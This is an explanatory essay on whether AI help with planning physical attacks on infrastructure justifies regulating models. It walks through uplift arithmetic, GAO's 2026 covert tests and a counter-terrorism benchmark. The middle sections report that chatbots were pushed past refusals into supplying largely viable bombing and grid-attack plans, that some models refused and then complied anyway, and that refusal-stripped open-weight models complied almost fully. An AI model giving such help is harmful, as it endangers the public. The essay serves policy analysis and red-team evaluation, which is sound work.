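# Does the risk of AI-assisted attacks on physical infrastructure justify regulating AI models?

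## What the question is and how it arose

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems a society depends on, such as power, water, transport, communications and nuclear sites. Some people who work on AI policy argue that advanced AI models could help attackers plan and carry out damaging physical attacks on these systems, and that governments should therefore regulate the models. Critics answer that attackers seldom fail because they lack information, and more often fail because they lack materials, skill, access to the target or the ability to organise people. Few on either side doubt that such attacks can do serious damage. The two sides disagree about how much danger AI models add, and whether regulating the models is a sensible way to remove it.

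### The terms

American law defines critical infrastructure as any system or asset, physical or virtual, so vital that its loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health and safety. Federal policy sorts these assets into 16 sectors. They include dams, nuclear reactors and water systems, but also commercial facilities, financial services and food, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A warning that AI threatens "critical infrastructure" may therefore refer to assets of very different importance.

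A physical attack damages equipment or buildings by physical means, such as cutting a telephone cable with a spade, whereas a cyberattack might silence a telephone exchange by breaking into its computers. Most official writing on AI and infrastructure deals mainly with cyberattacks. Evidence about cyberattacks does not automatically apply to physical attacks, because a model can do much of a cyberattacker's work on a computer, but a physical attacker must at some point handle objects and get near a place or send a machine there.

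Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other sources open to them. The baseline is what the same person could do without the model, for example with a search engine. If three of ten beginners repair a boiler using a search engine, and five of ten similar beginners succeed when they also have a chatbot, the baseline is three in ten and the uplift is two in ten. Without the baseline, the five successes would not show how much the chatbot had helped.

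A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a British government paper, gives nearly the same definition, referring to "today's most advanced models". The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have been examples. A leading model will soon be overtaken and lose the label, but it can still do everything it could do at its release. A rule that covers only frontier models will therefore in time stop covering abilities that once worried the people who wrote it.

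Model regulation places legal duties on those who develop or release AI models. For example, a law could require a company to test each new model for dangerous abilities and report the results before release. Use-based regulation governs what people do with AI, whichever model they use, and could include a ban on using a chatbot to plan an attack. Planning a bombing is already a crime, with or without a chatbot, so supporters of model regulation have to explain what a government gains by also placing duties on developers before anyone has committed an offence.

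### The argument as a chain of claims

The case for regulation comes down to four claims:

1. AI models can help people plan physical attacks on infrastructure.
2. That help raises the expected harm, meaning the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do.
3. Rules on models would reduce the added harm.
4. The rules would do so at a reasonable cost.

Each claim depends on the one before it, so a critic has to break the chain in only one place.

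The claim that models can help plan attacks is the easiest to test, because researchers can question a model and have experts check its answers. But that help could range from collecting scattered public facts into one document to correcting a beginner's mistakes as they happen, and evidence that a model can do the first does not show that it can do the second.

Most of the disagreement is about whether a model's help leads to harm. A sound plan adds little danger if the person who asked for it would have found one anyway or would never have acted on it. But a model could raise the danger without improving anyone's plan, for instance if more people attempted attacks because the preparation looked less daunting, or if one person could manage without accomplices who might have given the plot away. The size of the possible damage also matters. Even a small rise in the probability of an attack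 that could leave a region without power for weeks might justify measures to prevent it, while a similar rise in the probability of a broken fence would not.

Whether rules would reduce the harm depends on what attackers do when a model refuses to help. They may turn to a search engine, a model from a country with laxer laws, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall once it is published. Regulation removes only the help that attackers cannot get from these substitutes.

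Regulating AI models would affect more than developers' budgets. An engineer who designs protection for a substation asks some of the same questions as an attacker, so a model that refuses to help the attacker will often refuse the engineer too. The money and political effort spent on regulation could also go to guards, spare equipment or quicker repairs. The last two improve resilience, the ability of infrastructure to withstand an attack and recover quickly.

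The word "justify" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the infrastructure risk is enough on its own to warrant rules on models, or that it is one reason among several, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The second position is much easier to defend, since the other dangers would help justify the burden of regulation. A supporter of regulation could then concede a good deal about the risk to power stations without giving up the conclusion.

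### The objection that information is seldom the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step that most limits whether an attack succeeds. If a group has a workable plan but cannot obtain a component, a better plan does not help. Critics of the case for regulation think this is the usual situation. They can therefore accept demonstrations that chatbots help with planning and still oppose regulation, because they dispute how much that help increases the expected harm.

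British officials took a similar view early on. In an October 2023 government assessment, they accepted that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) could improve terrorists' attack planning and weapons development. But they judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to using it for sophisticated physical attacks. On the probability scale published with the assessment, "almost certainly" means 95 to 100%.

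That forecast ran only to 2025, which has passed. The same officials also gave the counterargument, naming components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge (skill learned by doing that written instructions do not fully convey) as barriers that would persist. But they added that these barriers "have been falling" and that AI could speed the fall. A text generator cannot supply parts, but it may help an inexperienced attacker by tutoring them.

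In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, pointed out that the AI cannot go to the store for you. He expects this limit to loosen as companies build AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as describe them. His example is a holiday, which a chatbot can plan and an agent could one day book. Booking a holiday is quite different from building or carrying something, so the example supports a worry about purchasing and logistics more than one about manual skill.

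The objection is an empirical claim that can be true of some attackers and attacks and false of others. An experienced saboteur and an angry novice, for example, get stuck at different steps. Even if the objection is usually right, the exceptions could in principle justify a rule if they were bad enough.

### From a line in the guidelines to Congress

Despite its assessment, the British government said it would not "rush to regulate", according to CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*. The same month, on 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in each infrastructure sector and told them to repeat the assessment every year.

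In December 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that coordinates infrastructure protection, drew up a preliminary list of AI risk categories. DHS kept these categories in the guidelines it issued to infrastructure owners and operators in April 2024. The three categories were attacks that use AI, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on, and failures in the design or running of those systems. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*, the first category included the use of AI to "enhance, plan, or scale physical attacks", which is the premise of the argument for regulation.

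DHS gave physical attacks only a few words. *Security Snippets*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the department's examples of attacks using AI, and nearly all concern computers: compromised supply chains, autonomous malware and the theft of intellectual property. The one physical example is an automated attack by autonomous systems, which differs from a person asking a chatbot for a plan. DHS advised infrastructure owners to build a culture of risk management, study how their own organisation uses AI, measure the risks and act on them. That is reasonable advice for a water company that is installing AI, but it does little about an outsider who plans an attack with somebody else's model.

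In November 2024, DHS turned some of its attention to AI developers with a framework of roles and responsibilities. *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (Security Today, 2024) reported that the framework had recommendations for cloud and computing providers and AI developers as well as for infrastructure owners. The recommendations were not legally binding, so the framework still did not regulate AI models.

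By then the agencies had finished their first round of assessments, and GAO had begun to check them. Nine agencies had submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure. GAO listed six steps that a sound assessment should include and counted how many of the 17 included each in full.

| Step | Assessments that did it in full (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Document the method | 15 |
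| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 |
| Identify the potential risks, including their likelihood | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify measures to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 |

GAO uses "level of risk" to mean the combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, which is the same as the expected harm in the argument for regulation. No agency had fully evaluated it. Most had described threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts, but only one had estimated likelihood. As a result, the agencies listed many protective measures but could not show which ones addressed the largest dangers.

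The agencies had some good excuses. They had only ninety days and little history to learn from, and the template DHS gave them left out likelihood and level of risk. The gap doesn't support either side of the dispute, since a risk that nobody has measured may be large or small. The assessments covered every kind of AI risk in a sector, including failures of an operator's own software, so even a complete set might have included little about physical attacks in particular. GAO also withheld the details of individual sectors as potentially sensitive. Still, the assessments were the natural place to look for an official estimate, and they did not contain one.

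The government has not fixed this. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully address likelihood. DHS then accepted GAO's recommendation and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. That month President Trump ordered a review of federal policy on preparedness and infrastructure. DHS has since told GAO that the review has paused work under the national security memorandum on infrastructure protection, and that no sector risk assessments can go ahead until it ends. As of July 2026, GAO listed the recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027.

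A planned National Risk Register, which would identify and quantify risks to infrastructure, may provide a substitute. CISA committed to helping the White House develop it in a strategy published on 26 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. Whether the register will cover AI-assisted physical attacks is unclear. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026), which covers the technology in the strategy, describes AI-enabled threats only as threats to computer systems.

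GAO's tests of chatbots brought the question to Congress. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four supplied information that could help someone plan an attack. Anthropic, which makes Claude, questioned whether the tests had shown any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO released its findings on 18 November, and Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who had requested the work, responded by calling for stricter measures. She wants stronger safeguards (measures that stop a model from helping with harm) before companies release their models, along with regular updates and the reporting of illegal activity to law enforcement, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. WFTV's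 *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that one of the committee's first hearings will be on the risks of AI.

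## How to work out the harm that AI adds

Risk analysts usually estimate expected harm by multiplying three quantities, which they call threat, vulnerability and consequences. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, describes this as the canonical formula of the field. On the common reading, threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequences are the damage. Where several attacks a year are possible, the number of attempts can replace the first probability:

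> expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

The harm that AI adds is the result with AI minus the result at the baseline.

A physical attack on infrastructure has roughly four steps: planning, obtaining materials, building what the plan requires, and getting access to the target and carrying out the attack. The chance that every step succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. Each of these is the chance that the step succeeds if the earlier ones did. For example, the chance for materials is the chance that a group with a workable plan can get what the plan calls for.

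### The most that help with one step can do

Suppose a model helps with only one step of an attack and raises that step's chance of success from p to q. Nothing else in the formula changes, so expected harm is multiplied by q/p, which is at most 1/p because q cannot exceed 1. The model can therefore at most double the harm if the step already succeeds half the time, and can add at most about 11% if it already succeeds nine times in ten.

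The ceiling gives a way to check the critics' objection. If information is seldom the bottleneck, attackers must already have a high chance p of making a workable plan without AI, so even a perfect planning assistant would add little. Planning help can still matter when materials are hard to get. Doubling the chance of a workable plan doubles expected harm however scarce the materials are, although the doubled amount is still small if they are very scarce.

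The most that AI can add also depends on the attacker. An experienced saboteur who produces a sound plan 95% of the time gains almost nothing from help with planning, while a novice who manages it 5% of the time could in principle become 20 times as dangerous. An average would describe neither, so it is better to calculate the added harm for each kind of attacker and then add the results.

The 1/p limit applies only to the chance of success. A model could also make a step cheaper or quicker without making it more likely to work, and cheaper steps may lead to more attempts. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) accounts for this by including experts' judgments of the relative cost of each phase of past cyberattacks in its search for bottlenecks.

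### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. They show how the arithmetic behaves and say nothing about how dangerous AI is.

Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, and a successful attack does $50 million of damage. AI helps them with planning and building but not with getting materials or access.

| Step | Chance without AI | Ceiling (1/p) | Chance with AI | Actual multiplier |
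| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Materials | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Building | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Access and execution | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| All four | 1% | 100 | 3.6% | 3.6 |

Without AI, ten attempts a year with a 1% chance of success give one success per decade on average, or $5 million of expected harm a year. Better planning raises the chance of success to 1.8% and the yearly harm to $9 million. Help with building raises them to 3.6% and $18 million. If AI also doubles attempts to 20 a year by encouraging more people to try, expected harm reaches $36 million a year, $31 million more than without AI.

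The calculation can also include a much rarer event that would cost $10 billion. If AI raises the event's yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.3%, its expected cost rises from $10 million to $30 million a year. In total, AI then adds $51 million a year to a baseline of $15 million.

Better planning alone accounts for only $4 million of the $51 million. Most of the rest depends on the assumptions that AI helps people build things and that it brings in new attackers. Tests in which a chatbot writes a plan, like the ones GAO ran in spring 2026, help directly in estimating the planning figure but hardly at all in estimating the other amounts.

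The rare event accounts for $20 million, nearly two-fifths of the total, and its figure is the hardest to check against experience. A decade without a catastrophe is 99% likely if the yearly chance is 0.1% and 97% likely if it is 0.3%, so such a decade would give us almost no evidence about which chance was right.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The steps of an attack are not independent, so multiplying their overall success rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose that five of ten groups are competent and always succeed at both obtaining materials and building, while the other five always fail at both. Each step has a success rate of one half, and multiplying the two rates gives a quarter, but half the groups complete both steps. The calculation should instead use the building success rate among groups that obtained materials, which is 100% in this example.

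AI can change even these conditional chances, because it changes which groups get through the early steps. In the worked example, AI got an extra 40% of groups past planning. Those groups would have failed at planning without AI, and they may well be worse at the later steps too. If their chance of completing the later steps is half that of the other groups, the overall chance rises from 1% to 1.4% instead of 1.8%.

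These errors can be large. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses two methods to estimate the chance that an attempt to take over an organisation's network succeeds from start to finish. Multiplying the chances of success at each phase gives 0.084, while end-to-end evidence, for a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives 0.60. The paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. Two plausible causes are that the phases depend on each other and that an attacker who fails at one can often try again. Since multiplying the phases gave the lower figure here, a low result from that method is only weak evidence that an attack is unlikely to succeed.

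AI may change the damage from each successful attack as well as the chance of success. If it raised the damage per success from $50 million to $75 million, the $36 million in the example would become $54 million. Attackers might also use AI to go after bigger and better-protected targets, in which case their chance of success could fall while expected harm rose.

The doubling of attempts needs the same scrutiny. The example gives the ten new groups the same 3.6% chance of success as the original ten. If the newcomers are beginners with a 1% chance, expected harm is $23 million a year, not $36 million. More attempts also give the police more purchases, conversations and reconnaissance to notice. If the police stopped half of the 20 groups early, expected harm would be back at $18 million even if every group had a 3.6% chance, and the arrests would leave fewer attackers for next year.

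Unlike earthquakes, attackers also decide whether and when to act. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to the three-factor formula for this reason. According to Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, several methods of prioritizing American infrastructure for protection relied on that formula.

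One of Brown and Cox's examples applies well to AI, although the paper predates chatbots. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans, which have a 30% and a 60% chance of working. Without further information, the attacker picks the second and succeeds 60% of the time. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether each plan would work, there is a 28% chance that neither would and that no attack takes place. Brown and Cox call this the lowest-risk case for the defender, because an attack is no longer certain. But every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, and the expected harm is greater. An AI model that accurately judged people's plans could likewise lead to fewer attempts but more successes, and anyone who counted only attempts would wrongly conclude that the model had reduced the risk.

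Brown and Cox advise defenders to work out the range of probabilities for each attack that is consistent with what the attacker might learn, instead of insisting on a single probability. Defenders would then choose the protection whose worst case is least bad.

### Estimates from a model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula of this kind to nine types of AI-assisted cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, then multiplies these by the chance of success and the damage. To estimate the chance of success, it starts with a standard catalogue of 14 things that attackers try to do inside a network and keeps only those whose failure would end the attack. It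 then estimates the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it did.

Their fullest example is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people, and the victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees. The baseline, before any help from AI, looks like this:

| Factor | Best guess | How they arrived at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
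| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | Started from about 700 ransomware affiliates and narrowed by size, target and method |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Weighed three estimates: 150 from the team's working time, 350 from past successes, 400 from the successes a group needs to keep going |
| Chance that every step succeeds | 6.4% | Multiplied nine uncertain steps, each with a chance of 50% to 90% |
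| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Added the average ransom, counting victims who refuse to pay, to the cost of recovery |

Multiplying these guesses gives about $102 million a year. Each guess is uncertain (the range for the number of groups is 1 to 40), but Murray and colleagues could check them against recorded ransom payments, which came to $813 million in 2024. If all ransomware affiliates earned as much per person as these groups, they would collect about $600 million a year in total.

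To measure AI ability, the team used two benchmarks of hacking tasks. They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The method, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in general form, then combines the experts' ranges by drawing thousands of random samples from them. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware case, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight cases, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. To save the human experts' time, the team asked for no new estimate where a factor's baseline chance was already 85% or more. This makes little difference because, under the 1/p ceiling, help with such a step can raise the total by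 at most 18%.

In seven of the nine cases, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline, and an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks raised it much further. Models have improved a great deal in the past year, so the second setting is probably closer to the present. In the other two cases, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell with late-2025 AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to an artefact of the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled the average down.

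No single factor drove the increases across the nine cases. The team split each rise among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's multiplier. In the invented example above, this method would attribute 65% of the rise in ordinary attacks to better success and 35% to extra attempts. Attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' reasons included the arrest problem described earlier, since more attacks bring a greater risk of detection.

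The estimates are very uncertain. For the ransomware case with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 5th to 95th percentile range for yearly harm ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed well on probabilities, and most of their disagreement was about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also assumed that attackers could bypass any safeguards and get a model's full help, and that defenders would not respond with new defences. Both assumptions push the estimates up.

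### What carries over to physical attacks

Much of the procedure would work unchanged for physical attacks. An analyst could set a baseline first, keep only the steps whose failure ends the attack, ask for each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, and collect a range with each best guess. Murray and colleagues also suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards. That factor would help in judging rules on models, since strengthening safeguards is one of the main things such rules could do.

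The study's numbers would not carry over to physical attacks. Two of its nine cases concern infrastructure, and expected harm rose in both, but they are cyberattacks on electricity companies by highly capable state teams. The study left out attacks on critical infrastructure by hobby hackers as unrealistic, whereas the argument about physical attacks is largely about whether AI could make amateurs dangerous.

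Ransomware attacks are also easier to repeat than physical attacks. A ransomware group that makes 200 attempts a year, each with a 6.4% chance of success, can expect about 13 successes and loses a few days' work on each failure. A group that attacks a physical site with the same odds will most likely fail, and its members may be in prison before they can try again. The chance of success on the first attempt and the chance of arrest therefore matter far more for physical attacks.

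The benchmarks are also a poor fit for physical attacks. Hacking benchmarks test some of the work that hackers do, yet the experts found it hard to say what skill at hacking implied about skill at negotiating a ransom. A written test could give some evidence about planning a physical attack and perhaps about troubleshooting, but much less about obtaining materials, working with one's hands or getting into a site. Evidence on those has to come from past attacks and from trials with people.

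Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate damage around an average, but they suspect that rare, enormous losses make up much of the true expected harm. They recommend modelling those losses separately, as the invented example does with its $10 billion event. Separate modelling matters more for infrastructure, where one long regional blackout could cause more harm than many years of smaller incidents.

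The method is least helpful where the baseline is close to zero. If no amateur has ever attempted a certain kind of attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and any multiple of it is still zero. The 1/p ceiling doesn't help either, because it grows without limit as p shrinks. Analysts have to directly estimate the number of attempts with AI.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how much AI could add to another rare threat that needs physical work, an epidemic deliberately started by one person or a very small group. Righetti starts with the number of people at various levels of training, then estimates what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, and what share of those remaining would try in a given year. The AI scenario assumes a system that coaches people through both laboratory work and operational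 planning, with no new protective measures. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises less because most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti assumes are much less inclined to try.

Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were a little lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline is 0.02% to 1.4%, so its upper end is above the central estimate with AI. Much of the uncertainty is about how many capable people would try, which no test of an AI model measures.

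## What AI models supply when asked to plan an attack

Planning is the step of an attack that outsiders can study most easily, because a tester can question a chatbot and show the answers to people who can judge whether a plan would work. Two organisations did this in 2026. GAO prompted four chatbots for hours at a time until each had supplied enough for a plan. A London non-profit asked 27 models single questions and compared the answers with what a web search would find.

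### GAO's four covert tests

GAO usually reviews the work of federal agencies, but Senator Hassan asked it to report on how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO dated its 61-page report 16 October and released it on 18 November. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) gives the title as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

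GAO investigators used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. They tested the consumer versions available that spring: Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. GAO's internal experts helped them choose two scenarios: a bombing that would kill or injure many people, and an attack on the electrical grid that would damage the economy. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran one test on each platform. They posed as ordinary users, and the companies did not know about the tests.

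Only two of the four tests concerned the grid and are relevant to the risk of blackouts. The other two involved bomb plans for large commercial buildings, which count as critical infrastructure under the broad American definition.

Each of the four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards every time and had usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It withheld the prompts and methods and replaced the platforms' names with letters, so readers cannot tell which company's chatbot contributed to which plan.

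The chatbots' answers covered targets, timing and methods, and some included maps or images. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the finished plans from these answers, outside sources and their own experience. It is unclear how much of each plan came from AI. The investigators do covert testing for a living, so they probably know better than most people what a plan needs and what to ask next. A novice with the same chatbot might have produced a less complete plan, and the investigators might have done nearly as well without a chatbot.

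### What GAO found when it checked the plans

To judge the plans, the investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted specialists. Kevin Walsh of GAO told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had looked at one of the explosives recipes and confirmed that the device would detonate. Other experts said the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Overall, GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

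The plans contained mistakes. A map showed roads in the wrong place, one plan overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see, and a proposed date did not match any scheduled event.

Walsh said that the grid plans had some hiccups while the explosives plans had no hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. But the wrong date seems to come from an explosives plan, since CBS News describes one of those as timed around public events. Walsh may have meant only that the technical content had no hallucinations.

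All the reported mistakes concern local facts. Models can learn general technical knowledge from many texts, but the layout of a particular place may appear in few or none. If the pattern holds, chatbots are weakest on facts that someone has to check in person, as GAO's investigators did. A few errors in four plans are weak evidence of a pattern, though, and models that can search maps and images will probably make fewer such errors.

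The specialists judged whether a design would work if somebody competent carried it out, so their approval is weak evidence that a beginner could build it. IBTimes UK also reports that the investigators changed some of their checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction.

GAO concluded that malicious actors who carried out the plans "could have caused grave harm" to the country. It also said that it had assessed only whether the platforms' information could help with planning, and that the success of an actual attack would depend on circumstances beyond that information. The warning about grave harm therefore applies only if somebody carries out the plan, which the critics think is hard.

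### The companies' replies

Anthropic raised the most basic objection, that GAO had not established what its investigators could have done without a model and so had no measure of uplift. GAO had nonetheless made a claim about uplift when it wrote that the platforms completed in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months". In reply, GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. The estimate of weeks or months is therefore an informed guess by people with experience of investigations.

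GAO's four tests had no comparison group. A controlled comparison would give the same task to two groups, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and have experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them. If the true success rates were 30% with a search engine and 50% with a chatbot, as in the earlier example of boiler repair, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

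GAO also agreed with Anthropic that its results held only for the moment of testing, and that the trials were too few to reach statistical significance or show which platform was safest. Even if a tester had only a 50% chance of succeeding against each platform, all four attempts would succeed one time in 16. The errors in the grid plans are also hard to interpret. The chatbots may have handled that subject worse, or the two weaker chatbots may have happened to get the grid scenario. Random assignment would give that scenario to any particular pair of platforms one time in six.

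None of this undermines GAO's narrower finding that a determined and experienced user can get attack-planning information from leading chatbots. One success is enough to show that, and GAO had four. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system. It said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail.

However, Anthropic could not verify the findings and, in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason to keep its methods out of a public report, but outsiders cannot easily check the work without them, and companies need the details to fix the faults.

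OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis added. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that someone could use in an attack. Like Anthropic's question about what the investigators would have achieved without AI, OpenAI's objection concerns how much the AI added.

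OpenAI also reviewed 325 of the responses and said that three fell short of its policies. It ran the underlying requests again on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the requests behind those three and generally responded with more refusals and safer alternatives. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company itself, and rerunning old requests is an easier test for the model than a live one, where an investigator who meets a refusal can try something else.

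Three lapses in 325 is a failure rate of just under 1%. A model that fails on 1% of requests has about a 96% chance of failing at least once in 325, if the failures are independent. A persistent user can therefore be likely to get something even when the failure rate per request is low. Whether a single failure matters depends on what the answer contains. Walsh told FedScoop that one company had counted more than 300 prompts, and that about a third each got a harmless answer, a refusal or a redirection to something safer. He thought the company was almost showing off its safeguards, even though GAO had still obtained what it was after.

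Google said that the tests involved earlier models and that it continues to improve its safeguards. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, listed improvements at every layer of its technology since the tests. It also said that it moderates different customers differently and that the paid American accounts GAO used are lower-risk than free or foreign ones. If so, GAO may have faced looser moderation than some other users would, though an attacker could also pay for an account.

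Some companies' systems reacted only after the investigators had read the answers. One suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors. A late reaction can still matter if it leads the company to warn the police, which is one reason Hassan wants developers to report illegal activity.

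### A benchmark with a search baseline

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with technology companies and governments against terrorists' use of the internet, took up the question that GAO had left out of scope. Its press release of 1 July 2026, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, introduced the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a set of test questions about terrorist misuse with a method for grading the answers. The United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate supports the organisation, according to the German broadcaster DW.

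The team began with a catalogue of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (the press release counts 151) and tested 26 of them in this pilot. It sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up. The questions came in three versions, with the user's stated purpose ranging from openly harmful to benign, so that the team could see how much it affected the answer.

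To estimate the baseline, the team had an AI agent run equivalent web searches for each request. It gathered what a competent person could find in public sources in a comparable time, then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. For requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, the graders also considered accuracy, because a confident but false answer gives no uplift.

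Around a third of all responses gave usable uplift by this measure. The models refused fully 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. If the full refusals gave no uplift, roughly three-quarters of the remaining responses did. Counting refusals alone would have missed this, which is why Tech Against Terrorism argues that the severity of the help matters, not how often a model declines.

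Two of the models were open-weight models that third parties had modified to remove refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Assuming every model got the same number of questions, leaving these two out would lower the share of responses that gave uplift only from about 33% to about 28%, even if all their compliant answers gave uplift.

Models complied with 17% to 42% of requests depending on the purpose the user stated, although the technical content stayed the same. A model cannot check a stated purpose. Walsh similarly said of GAO's tests that current technology cannot work out the reason behind a question. This is a problem for regulators as well as developers, because a duty to refuse malicious users is hard to meet when models cannot tell them apart from other users.

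Refusals also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of requests about some other weapons. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in several areas closer to organising an attack, including some kinds of planning. The pilot's headline results have no separate figure for infrastructure, and subjects such as these are the closest it comes. Developers seem to have focused refusal training on the subjects that sound most obviously dangerous, which would leave weaker protection against requests for help with ordinary planning. Those requests also look most like legitimate work, so refusing more of them would affect more innocent users.

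A few chatbots account for most use, so the average across 27 models does not show how much help a typical user would get. It also does not show what a determined attacker could get, because an attacker can choose the most permissive model and ask again after a refusal. The pilot allowed no second attempts, so the team calls its figures a conservative floor.

The 27 models gave almost 2,500 responses, so each answered about 92 questions. If those questions were a random sample of dangerous requests, a single model's compliance rate would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way. Claude and Falcon3, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind, but small differences in the ranking may be due to chance. Results for a single model on one kind of misuse are based on only three or four answers.

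### Is the information online anyway?

Many critics think this adds little danger, because whatever a chatbot tells an attacker is already on the internet. GAO partly supported this view, writing that the details the platforms supplied were "not novel" and that many of the specifics were available online.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, argues that finding a dangerous text online differs from having a model privately recreate its contents, add technical information and keep coaching and encouraging the reader. In a pilot test by his organisation, 15 of 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what is publicly available online. Nine of those 15 models gave technically accurate material that someone could act on.

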